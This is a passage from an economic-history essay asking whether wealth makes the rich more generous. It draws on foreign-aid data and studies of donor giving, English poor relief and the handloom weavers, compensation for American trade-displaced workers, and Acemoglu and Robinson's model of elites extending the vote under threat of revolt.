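The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) expects aid to fall by another 6.9% in 2026, which would lower it from 0.25% of GNI to 0.23%, and to reach 0.21% by 2028. These figures use the older net method. If donors kept their shares at the 2025 level, economic growth would raise aid by 4.4% by 2028, but the OECD expects it to fall by 9.9%.

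Only 23 of the 34 donors answered the survey behind the projections. Where the OECD had neither a survey answer nor an announced budget, it assumed that a donor would keep giving the same share, so the figures for 2027 and 2028 may be too high. Its projections a year earlier underestimated the fall in 2025.

Aid to the poorest countries is falling by more than the average. Donor countries' direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025, and the OECD expects it to fall a further 11.6% in 2026. That would be its lowest level since the early 2000s in real dollars, not only as a share of income. For Africa, these cuts nearly erase two decades of growth in the amount given, which had been the reassuring part of the record.

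### Do richer donors give a larger share?

The long decline does not settle whether wealth itself lowers the share, since so much else changed. Several economists have tried to isolate the effect of wealth by following many donors over time. Round and Odedokun used yearly data on 22 donors from 1970 to 1999. They accounted for each donor's usual level of giving and estimated how its share changed with its income, its population, other donors' aid and other factors. Donors gave a larger share as their income per person rose. Their estimates of the effect vary, but a typical one implies that doubling a donor's income adds almost 0.3 percentage points to the share.

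The total share still fell over the same period, because some donors gave a larger share while others gave a smaller one. The table shows Round and Odedokun's averages for some donors' aid, minus loan repayments, as a percentage of GDP.

| Donor | 1970–80 | 1991–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Norway | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Sweden | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Finland | 0.14 | 0.42 |
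| Australia | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| United States | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The unweighted average of the countries' shares rose slightly, from 0.36% to 0.40%. Weighted by income, the average fell, because the United States, whose share fell, has an economy many times larger than Denmark's. Part of the American fall came from a change in definition, since from 1997 ODA no longer included aid to Israel, which had been about a third of American aid. But the decline extended well beyond the United States. After allowing for income, Round and Odedokun found a downward trend in nearly all their calculations for the G7, the group of seven large rich economies. The trend was usually between 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points a year, but it does not show what caused the decline.

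*Determinants of Donor Generosity* (Fuchs, Dreher and Nunnenkamp, 2012) tested 48 possible influences on 22 donors' aid between 1976 and 2008. Few mattered reliably. Unemployment, the government's ideology and the needs of poor countries did not, while donors with an independent aid agency gave slightly more. Income per person was one of the few reliable influences, and a 10% rise in it added 0.016 percentage points to aid's share of national income in the short run and 0.065 points in the long run.

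Results like these can depend on which other influences a researcher includes, so Fuchs and colleagues repeated the calculation 4,089 times with different combinations. The effect of income was positive and statistically significant every time. Two of seven earlier studies had found no significant positive effect.

### Why the share fell anyway

The long-run effect is about four times the short-run one because aid budgets change slowly. A donor carries over about 75% of any change in its share to the following year, so an initial increase of 1 builds up to 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² and so on, which comes to about 4. Fuchs and colleagues estimate the first-year effect as 0.1655 times the change in the logarithm of income. If income triples, the share should eventually rise by:

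0.1655 × ln 3 / (1 − 0.7528) ≈ 0.74 percentage points

That would raise aid from 0.49% of donors' income in 1960 to over 1.2%. The median donor's income more than tripled, but the share given as aid fell by nearly half. Applying an estimate based on 33 years of data to more than six decades is risky, but that alone would not explain why the share fell instead of rising.

Most of the explanation lies in what the estimate measures. Fuchs and colleagues included year effects, which adjust for anything that raised or lowered all donors' shares in a given year. These remove the effects of the end of the Cold War and worldwide recessions, as intended, but also the effect of income growth that all donors had in common.

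In a made-up example, two donors each give 0.40% of their income. Twenty years later, the first donor's income has doubled and it gives 0.35%, while the second's income has grown by half and it gives 0.20%. Year effects remove the average fall of 0.125 percentage points, so the estimate depends only on the difference between the donors. Because the donor whose income grew faster now gives the larger share, the estimated effect of income is strongly positive, even though both donors' shares fell.

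So the main estimate shows that donors who grow richer relative to the others tend to give a larger share of their income than the others do, but it can't show how that share changes when all donors grow richer together.

Fuchs and colleagues also ran the calculation without year effects, and tripling income then adds only about 0.42 points. This version lets shared growth count, but it holds other things constant that did not stay constant, including what other donors give. A donor in this version cuts its share by 0.35 points in the short run for every point that the others add on average, apparently because it leaves the work to them. If all donors triple their income together, each one's increase discourages the rest. Allowing for this reduces the gain to:

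0.1028 × ln 3 / (1 − 0.7342 + 0.3512) ≈ 0.18 percentage points

Other changes could outweigh an effect that small. But the effect depends heavily on donors leaving the work to one another, and Round and Odedokun found the opposite, that donors give more when others do. If they are right, shared growth should have raised aid even further, which makes the puzzle harder to solve. Their result may instead reflect donors responding to the same events, which would tend to make their aid rise and fall together even if they ignored each other, so neither study settles the question.

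Some of the link between income and giving may also come from countries that were only starting to give aid. Spain's average share rose from 0.09% in the 1980s to 0.23% in the 1990s, and Portugal's rose from 0.07% to 0.25%. Both were catching up with richer countries, but they had also joined the European Community in 1986, when its other members already had aid programmes. A country can start giving aid only once, so these increases are weak evidence that an established donor will keep raising its share as it gets richer.

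Several things had the opposite effect. In the version without year effects, donors with more public debt gave less, and Round and Odedokun found that a donor gave a smaller share of its income as its population grew. Voters' values may have changed too. But the largest measurable change was in what donors stood to gain from giving.

### Altruism and interest

When the Cold War ended, rich countries had less need of allies in poor countries. According to Round and Odedokun, the share of income they gave in aid fell by 4.63% a year during the 1990s, or about a third over the decade, although their economies kept growing. Aid fell for three years in a row between 1992 and 1995. If it falls in 2026, as the OECD expects, that will be the second time it has fallen for three years in a row.

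Fuchs and colleagues measured the Soviet threat by the military spending of the Warsaw Pact up to 1990 and of Russia afterwards, with the 1985 level set at 100. A drop of 10 points lowered donors' aid shares by 0.009 percentage points in the short run. If the collapse of the Soviet Union took 80 points off the index, the share would fall by about 0.07 percentage points at first, and by about 0.12 points in the end if donors respond to each other as in the calculation above. The larger figure is close to the actual loss in the 1990s.

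This index has a 98.5% correlation with a simple marker for whether the Cold War was still on, so anything else that changed around 1990, such as growing doubts about whether aid worked, could produce the same match. Better evidence comes from a 2007 study that Fuchs and colleagues summarise. In it, Boschini and Olofsgård found that Western aid moved with Warsaw Pact military spending during the Cold War, so the link does not depend only on what happened when the war ended. They also found no sign that new aid to former communist countries came at the expense of developing ones, so a loss of strategic interest is a likelier cause of the fall in aid than a diversion of money.

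Donors had mixed motives for raising aid again after 2000. In 2005 the leaders of the large economies promised to increase aid by $50 billion and to double aid to Africa by 2010, but critics later calculated that they fell more than a third short of the $50 billion. The United States also gave much more after the September 2001 attacks. Fuchs and colleagues cite earlier work that found a general rise in aid during the "War on Terror", but they found no separate effect in their own tests.

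Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid in 2025, more than the $28.1 billion that went to all the least developed countries combined. But $34.6 billion of Ukraine's aid came from the EU institutions, including $20.4 billion in loans with a gift portion of about $2.4 billion. Counting only the gift portion of those loans would reduce Ukraine's total to about $26.9 billion, slightly less than the least developed countries received, though some of their aid was also loans. Donor countries themselves, excluding the EU institutions, gave Ukraine $10.3 billion and the least developed countries $23.5 billion.

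Even on the lower count, Ukraine, a country at war on the EU's border, received nearly as much aid as the world's poorest countries combined. The United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91.1% in 2025, while 23 other donors, most of them European, increased theirs. Ukraine's needs were the same for every donor, so the difference must lie in how governments saw their interests or their duties.

Donors gave 0.26% of their income in aid in 2025, or about 0.23% excluding the cost of housing refugees at home. That cost depends more on how many refugees arrive than on how generous a government wants to be.

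The poorest countries get a small part of what remains. In 1981, donors promised to aim for at least 0.15% of their income for the least developed countries. Our World in Data's *Most OECD countries fail to reach the UN's target for aid* reports that most of them missed this target in 2022, with the United States and the United Kingdom each giving 0.08%. Low-income countries received 12.9% of all aid in 2024, compared with 21.5% for upper-middle-income countries, according to ONE Data's *Official development assistance*.

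Many governments have justified the latest aid cuts by citing military needs. *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Tian and Liang, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined this claim with case studies of Germany and the United Kingdom. The savings from aid were small compared with the planned increases in military spending, so governments had to find most of the money elsewhere. Aid may have been cut because it was easy to cut, since the people who lose it cannot vote in the countries that give it.

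Tian also reports that aid is now far below the level that the past relationship between donors' commitments and the world's needs would predict. This is hard to reconcile with Fuchs and colleagues' finding that greater need did not raise total aid. If donors did respond to need in the past, they have largely stopped.

Self-interest does not explain the most generous donors well. Norway gave 1.03% of its income in 2025, Luxembourg 0.99%, Sweden 0.85% and Denmark 0.72%. These countries are too small to expect their aid to direct world politics, and all four gave more in 2025 while most others were cutting. The wish for a good reputation probably doesn't explain giving this much, though it may play a part, and some of Luxembourg's increase went to Ukraine.

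Wealth doesn't explain why Sweden, Norway and Denmark give so much, because the United States is also very rich and gives a much smaller share of its income. Round and Odedokun found that countries where the poorest fifth received a larger part of national income gave more abroad, which suggests that some societies are more willing to share in general. The three Scandinavian countries have not kept raising their shares as they grew richer. Sweden and Norway give only a slightly larger share than they did on average in the 1990s, and Denmark gives a clearly smaller one.

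Some aid also goes to people who can do almost nothing for the donor. Herre and Arriagada (2024), in *Foreign Aid*, note that PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, has saved millions of lives, and that the vaccine organisation Gavi has vaccinated hundreds of millions of children. Treating HIV abroad may have improved America's reputation and slowed the spread of the disease, but a government that wanted only influence would hardly have chosen to keep millions of poor patients alive. Well-meant aid has not always had good results, and Herre and Arriagada mention an aid-supported sterilisation programme in India in the 1970s that critics count among aid's failures.

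The evidence suggests that donors have mixed motives, and that self-interest explains many of the large swings in aid. Concern for the recipients is real and has motivated some of the most valuable aid. But it has not been strong enough to make aid's share of income grow as donors got richer, or to protect aid when governments decided to spend less.

### What the cuts mean for health

The OECD expects health aid to fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. Aid for reproductive health and HIV could fall by up to 54.1%, for tuberculosis by up to 57.2% and for malaria by up to 59.6%. These projections assume that each donor will divide its aid in 2026 as it did in 2024, and apply those shares to the total the OECD expects it to give. The projected fall in health aid is so large mainly because the donors making the largest cuts had funded so much of it. The projections therefore cannot show whether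 governments chose to spare health or to cut it more than other aid.

The damage will depend on how much a country relies on outside money. Malawi and South Sudan each get about 60% of their health spending from abroad, and the OECD expects direct health aid from donor countries to fall by 50.8% in Malawi and 42.4% in South Sudan. If all of Malawi's outside funding fell at that rate, the country would lose about 30% of its health spending in two years. The OECD also projected that health aid would fall by about half in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which were both fighting Ebola outbreaks when it published the projections.

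Estimating deaths from these cuts requires knowing, besides the sums involved, how many people each programme was keeping alive, how soon they would die without it, and how much of the missing money other donors or the recipient countries' governments would replace. Deaths may not rise in proportion to the cuts. They would rise less if officials protected HIV drugs and cancelled training workshops instead, and more if clinics closed or deliveries stopped, because medicines that donors still paid for would then not reach patients.

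## Relief for displaced workers and the poor

Poor people have more leverage over the rich in their own country than over donors abroad. England taxed property to support the poor for more than three centuries, so it is a good place to test whether wealth made the rich more generous to them.

English laws of 1597–98 and 1601 required every parish, the basic unit of local government, to collect a tax called the "poor rate" and use it to support residents with no means of their own. The economic historian George Boyer notes that these laws followed decades of rising prices and then four bad harvests in a row. He thinks Parliament wanted both to prevent starvation and to keep order.

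### English poor relief from 1750 to 1900

The table shows how much England and Wales spent on relief under these laws. The economic historian Peter Lindert estimated the shares of national income, which end in 1881. Boyer reports them alongside his own index of inflation-adjusted spending per person.

| Year | Relief as a share of GDP | Real relief per person (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 0.99% | 46 |
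| 1776 | 1.59% | 64 |
| 1803 | 2.15% | 100 |
| 1821 | 2.66% | 114 |
| 1831 | 2.00% | 108 |
| 1841 | 1.12% | 62 |
| 1861 | 0.86% | 60 |
| 1881 | 0.70% | 69 |
| 1901 | – | 85 |

England's poor relief became more generous while income per person was growing little, if at all, and less generous once income was growing fast. Dividing relief per person by relief's share of GDP gives a rough index of income per person. By that index, income was slightly lower in 1821 than around 1750, but relief per person was two and a half times as high. Between 1821 and 1881, income per person more than doubled, while relief per person fell by 39%. The price data for the early years are poor and may hide some growth, but a moderate correction would not change the pattern.

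Much of the fall came in the 1830s, when Parliament changed the law. But from 1841 to 1881, relief per person rose by only 12%, while income per person rose by nearly 80% on the same index, which gives an income elasticity of about 0.2.

Falling need explains some of this. Historians broadly agree that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). But many people were still poor. In York in 1900, 3,451 people received relief at some point in the year, while a survey found 7,230 living in severe poverty. Boyer says that by then most workers considered relief shameful and many poor people went to great lengths to avoid it.

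### Why relief rose and then fell

Need also grew during the decades when relief was rising. Farm labourers' real wages in the grain counties of southern England fell by 19% between the late 1760s and 1795, and women and children in the same villages lost work as hand spinning declined. In 1795 the magistrates of Berkshire, meeting at Speenhamland, guaranteed each household a minimum income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. Other counties set similar minimums, usually only while food was expensive.

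England spent much more on relief than its neighbours on the Continent between 1795 and 1834, and need doesn't explain the difference. Boyer argues in *Politics and Welfare* that relief suited the farmers who controlled most rural parishes, where people with more property had more votes. Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. They could lay labourers off for the winter, let the parish feed them, and hire them again in summer. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers paid part of the bill although they hired nobody. Boyer concludes that some of the increase in relief spending was therefore a subsidy to farmers and not a transfer to labourers.

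Regional differences in relief fit this account. In 1802–03, Sussex, a grain county, spent 22.6 shillings per inhabitant on poor relief, compared with 8.9 in England and Wales as a whole. Where farmers kept livestock and needed about the same number of workers all year, fewer able-bodied labourers received relief. The historian Steven King disputes this account and attributes the differences to local attitudes to welfare, among both the poor and officials.

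Labourers who received relief had some leverage, because farmers wanted them nearby at harvest time. Revolt helped them less. Farm labourers in the south rose in the Captain Swing riots of 1830–31, which Boyer lists among the reasons the government appointed a commission on the Poor Laws in 1832. His other reasons are the rising cost of relief and the criticisms of economists such as Thomas Malthus, who argued that relief made poverty worse by encouraging the poor to have children they could not support.

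The commission wanted to abolish "outdoor" relief, meaning help in their own homes, for people able to work. To get relief, they would have to enter a workhouse. Parliament adopted part of this plan in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, often called the New Poor Law. The Act also weakened the farmers who had profited from the old system, and Boyer thinks this is one reason spending fell. Historians disagree about how strictly officials enforced the new rules, and many towns went on helping the unemployed at home. But real relief per person was 43% lower in 1841 than in 1831.

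Relief spending had begun to fall as a share of GDP before the Act, from 2.66% in 1821 to 2.00% in 1831, so the law cannot fully explain the decline. Relief was cut again in the 1870s, when a campaign known as the Crusade Against Outrelief persuaded local officials that outdoor relief, or help given at home, destroyed poor people's self-reliance. Its supporters expected to save money because most applicants would refuse the workhouse. The number of people receiving outdoor relief fell by a third in five years, even though the country was much richer than it had been under Speenhamland.

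### The handloom weavers

Cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms are among the best-known victims of a new machine, but an earlier one had made them prosperous. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines put hand spinners out of work but made yarn so cheap that demand for weavers soared, and many former spinners took up weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson think this experience probably shaped the early views of the economist David Ricardo, who told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour.

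There were about 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788, 184,000 in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

Power looms cannot explain the whole collapse in weavers' earnings. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when earnings had already more than halved. Weaving was easy to learn and a hand loom was cheap, so people kept entering the trade as pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson date the decline from about 1800, but Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, thinks weavers did well until the end of the Napoleonic Wars. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, and the weavers had no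 realistic hope of recovery.

The weavers had few other jobs to turn to. In 1820 the weaving factories employed only 11,000 people, often women and children, and other trades in the cotton districts already had more workers than they needed. The weavers also had little political power, since fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832.

### What the weavers asked for and what they got

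The weavers' main demand was a minimum wage. A committee of the House of Commons rejected the idea in 1808 as wrong in principle and impossible in practice, and another agreed in 1811. A later committee sided with the weavers, and in 1835 the Scottish MP John Maxwell asked permission to introduce a bill on wages. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, the official record of the debate, shows that MPs refused by 129 votes to 41.

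Most opponents accepted that the weavers were desperate but argued that the bill would make them poorer. Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, said that Parliament could not fix wages in one trade without fixing them in all. John Bowring, who had served on the committee, asked what a starving weaver would do if the legal rate was ten shillings and an employer offered nine. He also described Lyon, where the authorities had fixed minimum rates for silk weavers. Employers and weavers had both broken the agreement within a week, and an armed uprising followed.

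These objections had some merit, since a minimum wage for handloom weavers would have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Voting against one therefore does not prove that MPs were indifferent, but their unwillingness to offer anything else is stronger evidence that they were. William Gillon, who supported the bill, reminded the House that it had voted £20 million to slave owners in the West Indies when it abolished slavery. He challenged Thomson to propose the same sum for the weavers and offered to second it, but Thomson did not do so. Divided among 250,000 weavers, the money would have come to £80 each, or nearly five years' earnings at 1830 rates.

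Parliament was readier to pay for losses of property than for losses of skill or freedom. It compensated slave owners but paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, whose losses were far greater. In 1809 it had also awarded £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, an inventor of the power loom, who complained that others had infringed his patents. MPs could have answered that the weavers' losses were different from the slave owners', because Parliament had itself ended the owners' legal claims, while the weavers had lost to a cheaper way of making cloth, and governments seldom compensate people for competition. Lord Dudley Stuart objected to the preference for property in the debate of 1835, asking why the law protected a rich man's capital and not the labour that was a poor man's only capital.

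The state also took money from the weavers. The Corn Laws restricted imports of grain, which kept bread expensive and benefited landowners, and weavers paid taxes on other necessities. Several MPs who opposed a minimum wage wanted to repeal the Corn Laws instead. One supporter of the bill admitted that fixing wages was absurd but pointed out that Parliament already fixed a minimum price for corn. Weavers who received no relief may well have lost more from state policy than they gained.

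There was one serious plan to help weavers leave the trade. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, reported that parts of Lancashire were close to famine and that trade was unlikely to revive enough to bring the weavers' work back. It proposed spending £75,000 to settle 1,200 families, or 6,000 to 7,000 people, in North America. A charitable committee offered a third of the money if others provided the rest. Even if fully carried out, the plan would have reached fewer than 1% of the 800,000 people who, by Stuart's estimate, lived by weaving.

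The same report credited charity with saving the weaving districts from famine and from "the possible evils of riot and disturbance", so some donors may have given out of fear of unrest. It also noted that parishes full of unemployed weavers had to raise relief money from neighbours who were nearly as poor, and that some people who paid the poor rate had come to need help themselves.

Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived, spent 4.4 shillings per inhabitant on relief in 1831. This was less than half the national average and the least of the 15 counties for which Boyer gives figures. Spending was low partly because many other people in Lancashire had steady work, and most weavers were badly paid rather than unemployed. But no powerful group there had the southern farmers' reason to keep idle workers fed until harvest.

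The government did help some farm labourers move to the factory towns. In a December 1837 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Charles Hindley complained that official agents were arranging factory contracts for these labourers, while weavers who applied at the same factories were turned away. John Fielden, a manufacturer and the weavers' chief ally in Parliament, blamed this kind of neglect for the growing demand for the vote. Thomson replied that the government would adopt any workable remedy but did not know of one. He had opposed even an inquiry, saying it would raise false hopes.

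The inquiry went ahead anyway and produced little. One commissioner concluded that the weavers' best friends were those who would help them into other work. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, agrees with this advice but says that such help should come more from private charity than from the state.

New work eventually helped cotton workers' children more than compensation had helped the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rose after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks for people, and because workers gained votes and stronger unions, which they could use to claim a share of the profits. If AI could do the new tasks as well as the old ones, workers could no longer rely on new tasks to raise their wages.

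### The Robin Hood paradox

Like England, the rest of Europe did not give more as it grew richer. Lindert (1998), in *Poor relief before the Welfare State*, compared England with the Continent between 1780 and 1880. Richer countries gave the poor a larger share of national income than poorer countries did, but the share did not rise over the nineteenth century as incomes grew. Foreign aid shows much the same pattern. Richer donors tend to give a larger share of their income, but the share that donors give overall has fallen.

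Redistribution from rich to poor is least common when and where it seems most needed, a pattern Lindert calls the Robin Hood paradox. Part of the explanation is that poor societies have less to spare. Lindert (2017) lists widespread poverty among three restraints that held redistribution back before the twentieth century. But poverty did not always prevent it. Rijpma and Bavel (2015), in *How important were formalized charity and social spending*, estimate that organised relief reached as much as 3% of GDP in parts of western Europe between 1400 and 1850. That is four times the share England spent in 1881, when it was one of the richest countries in the world.

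Between 1906 and 1911, Britain introduced school meals for needy children, pensions for poor people over 70, and national insurance against sickness and unemployment. Other rich countries built similar programmes, and most now spend at least 20% of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, up from about 1% or less in the nineteenth century. Lindert's *Making Social Spending Work* (2021) finds that all prosperous countries moved towards redistribution from rich to poor over the past hundred years, and that the few reversals did not last.

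This is the best evidence so far that generosity can grow faster than income. If a country's income per person grows tenfold while social spending rises from 1% to 20% of GDP, social spending per person grows two-hundredfold, an income elasticity of about 2.3. It is unclear whether wealth caused the increase, because countries also widened the vote and built modern tax systems in the same period. In the sixty years before 1881, England's income more than doubled while its poor relief shrank.

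Most of the money also goes to a different group from the one the Poor Law served. In *Social policy and the least well-off*, Kenworthy (2025) points out that most of the welfare state is public insurance. People pay in when they are working and draw on it when they are old or ill, so middle-class taxpayers who vote for it are partly protecting themselves. Poor people benefit a great deal, since they pay less for the same cover. But nearly all the money goes to people who have worked, will work or can vote.

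According to Lindert's *Social spending and the welfare state*, the largest change in the make-up of social spending over two centuries has been a shift from investment in the young towards support for the elderly. Retired people have no labour to withhold, so the value of their work cannot explain this. Unlike children, they vote, but that is probably only part of the reason. Younger voters also benefit from this support, because they expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their own parents.

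### American workers and Chinese imports

Workers who lose their jobs in a modern democracy are useful to compare with the weavers, because they too have lost the value of a skill but can vote. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local areas to study what happened to American workers as imports from China grew between 1990 and 2007. Some of these areas made goods that China also exported, such as furniture, and others did not.

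For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, an area's wage income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by about $58 a year per resident, or nearly $90 per working-age adult. Transfers therefore replaced roughly a sixth of the lost wages.

Little of this money compensated workers for losing jobs to imports. The largest part was medical benefits, and pensions and disability benefits each rose by more than unemployment benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers harmed by trade, accounted for only 23 cents of the $58. The workers mostly received help because they were ill, disabled or old enough to retire, under programmes that covered everyone else too.

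Trade Adjustment Assistance dates from 1962 and paid for retraining, with income support while workers retrained. It seems to have worked fairly well for those who got it. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient or strict officials, and found that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly gain had faded by the end of that period.

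Political bargaining appears to have shaped the programme more than the size of workers' losses did. Congress created it as part of a law to reduce tariffs, and expanded or renewed it in 2002 and 2015, when presidents wanted new powers to negotiate trade deals. Supporters of trade needed votes from members of Congress who worried about lost jobs, and help for displaced workers was part of what they offered in return. Those powers expired in 2021, and the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed a year later, although the country was richer than ever.

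It also covered only losses from trade. Workers replaced by software did not qualify and had to rely on ordinary unemployment insurance, which lasts at most 26 weeks in most states. Losing a job to a machine is no easier than losing it to a foreign factory, but companies can usually adopt new software without asking Congress, so nobody has to win over the workers' representatives first.

Denmark has long spent well over 1% of its GDP on retraining, job placement and similar help for workers, while the United States has spent about 0.1%. Wealth cannot explain the difference, because income per person is higher in the United States. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and unions accept this partly because the state supports people between jobs. Danish workers therefore receive this support in return for cooperation they could withhold, as American workers did when Congress needed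 votes for a trade deal.

The vote alone has not won displaced workers full compensation. Those who lose from a particular change are usually a minority, and often live in a few districts, so a government can win elections without them. They do best when they share a risk with most other voters, as the old and the sick do, or when their consent is needed for the change that harms them. The handloom weavers had neither advantage, and although their losses were severe, they received committees of inquiry and sympathy rather than compensation.

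## How much votes, armies and tax revenue explain

British workers got little from the state when few of them could vote, and much more once most of them could. A rival to the wealth explanation is that rulers spend on people they need or fear, such as soldiers, taxpayers, voters and people who might revolt. If so, social spending grew in the twentieth century because ordinary people gained leverage, and a rich government that neither needed nor feared them would give them little.

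### A model of why elites share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the rich men who ran Western countries in the nineteenth century let poorer men vote, even though they could see that the poor would then tax them. To answer, they use a game between a rich elite and a poor majority. The elite in the game cares nothing for the poor, so α, the weight a giver puts on the recipient, is zero.

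Each year, the elite and the poor first learn whether the poor could carry out a revolution, which might become possible after a lost war or a slump. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and sets the tax rate itself. Next, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Taxes have an upper limit, because above a certain rate people move their work out of the taxed economy. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the rest to the poor.

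Suppose 80% of people are poor, the highest workable tax rate is 40%, and a revolution would destroy 52% of the country's wealth. The yearly incomes below are invented.

| | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 300 |
| Highest tax, shared equally | 70 | 220 |
| After a revolution | 60 | 0 |

In a dangerous year, the elite could keep power and pay the poor 70. But it cannot make a believable promise to continue the payments once the danger passes, because it will then have no reason to. If one year in twenty is dangerous, and the poor value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer is worth a steady 52.9 a year to them, so they would do better to revolt and get 60. The vote solves the problem because it lets the poor set the tax and collect 70 every year. The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back.

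If seven years in ten are dangerous, the offer of temporary payments is worth a steady 64.6, so the elite can buy peace without giving up power. A poor majority that is always ready to revolt may therefore get payments but not the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state before it became a real democracy. Between these two cases, the outcome depends on what the poor expect at the next crisis. The original paper has a single cut-off, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction.

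In this model, greater wealth can increase transfers without making the elite kinder. If each rich person earned 400 instead of 300, a revolution would bring each poor person 72 a year and the vote would bring 78. The elite has to give more because it has more to lose. If its wealth also paid for an army that could crush any revolt, the elite would give nothing.

Wealth might also matter by bringing about democracy. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts Acemoglu and Robinson's account with Seymour Martin Lipset's older modernization theory, in which economic growth leads to democracy. If Lipset was right, growth could be the underlying cause of transfers that people won by voting.

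### Did fear of revolution win the vote?

Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had broken out repeatedly in the two decades before the Reform Act of 1832. Another riot, in Hyde Park, preceded the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918 amid mass protests, while revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany.

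Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations and find them weaker. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they cannot easily explain why Sweden and Germany became democracies so much later than France. The hope of winning new voters does not explain the British Act of 1867 well either. The Conservatives who passed it enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where they were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered more for women's suffrage and describe the American evidence as more mixed.

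Fear of revolt is hard to measure, though, and politicians who wanted reform had good reason to exaggerate the danger. The poor also waited a long time to benefit. The Act of 1832 left the great majority without a vote, and Parliament passed the harsh New Poor Law two years later. Officials cut outdoor relief again in the 1870s, soon after many working men had gained the vote, and the main welfare programmes came only after 1906. School enrolment rose sooner, from 40% of ten-year-olds in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

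In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues give three reasons why democracy may not reduce inequality. The rich may capture the government, politicians may favour the middle class, or newly included groups may gain opportunities that only some of their members can use. Better tests of the vote's effect compare places where a particular group gained the vote at different times.

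### When women and Black southerners gained the vote

American states gave women the vote in different years, so researchers can look for changes after each state's law. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that legislators changed how they voted almost immediately and that local spending on public health rose suddenly, which paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, so a general rise in living standards is an unlikely cause.

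Women had sources of influence besides the vote. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, campaigners helped to win a federal Children's Bureau in 1912, eight years before women could vote nationwide. The vote also did not make all the early gains in spending permanent, as Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians reversed some of them.

In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) studied the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which abolished the literacy tests that southern officials had used to keep Black people from voting. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the seven southern states with such tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in the four without them.

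The researchers asked whether state governments then sent more money to counties where a larger share of residents were Black. Such counties might have gained anyway, so the researchers compared them with similar counties in the southern states that had no literacy test. Before the Act, the relationship between a county's Black population and its state funding had followed similar trends in both groups of states. Over the fifteen years after it, ending the tests raised state transfers per person by about 5% for every additional ten percentage points of Black population. For the average county in a state that had used the tests, this meant 12.4% more money. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports that the same researchers later estimated the increase at 16.4% over twenty years.

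Nearly three quarters of state transfers went to education, and Black teenagers became more likely to be in school in the counties that gained. The South had no Black governors and few Black state legislators in this period, so white politicians made most of these spending decisions. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" as governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting Black voters in the 1970s.

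Here the group stayed the same while its power changed, and the comparison with other southern states makes rising wealth and national changes in attitudes unlikely explanations. But Black southerners won the vote partly because the federal government forced southern states to drop the tests, and many people who supported that had little to gain from it themselves. Moral concern may therefore have helped give Black southerners the political power that later brought them money.

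### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Governments that fight large wars need ordinary people as soldiers, even if they do not need their votes. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass conscription was a major cause of high taxes on the rich in the twentieth century. Once a country had forced poor men to risk their lives, voters and politicians thought it unfair for rich people to stay at home and profit, so they demanded that the rich pay higher taxes. Some governments raised their top income tax rate as high as 91%.

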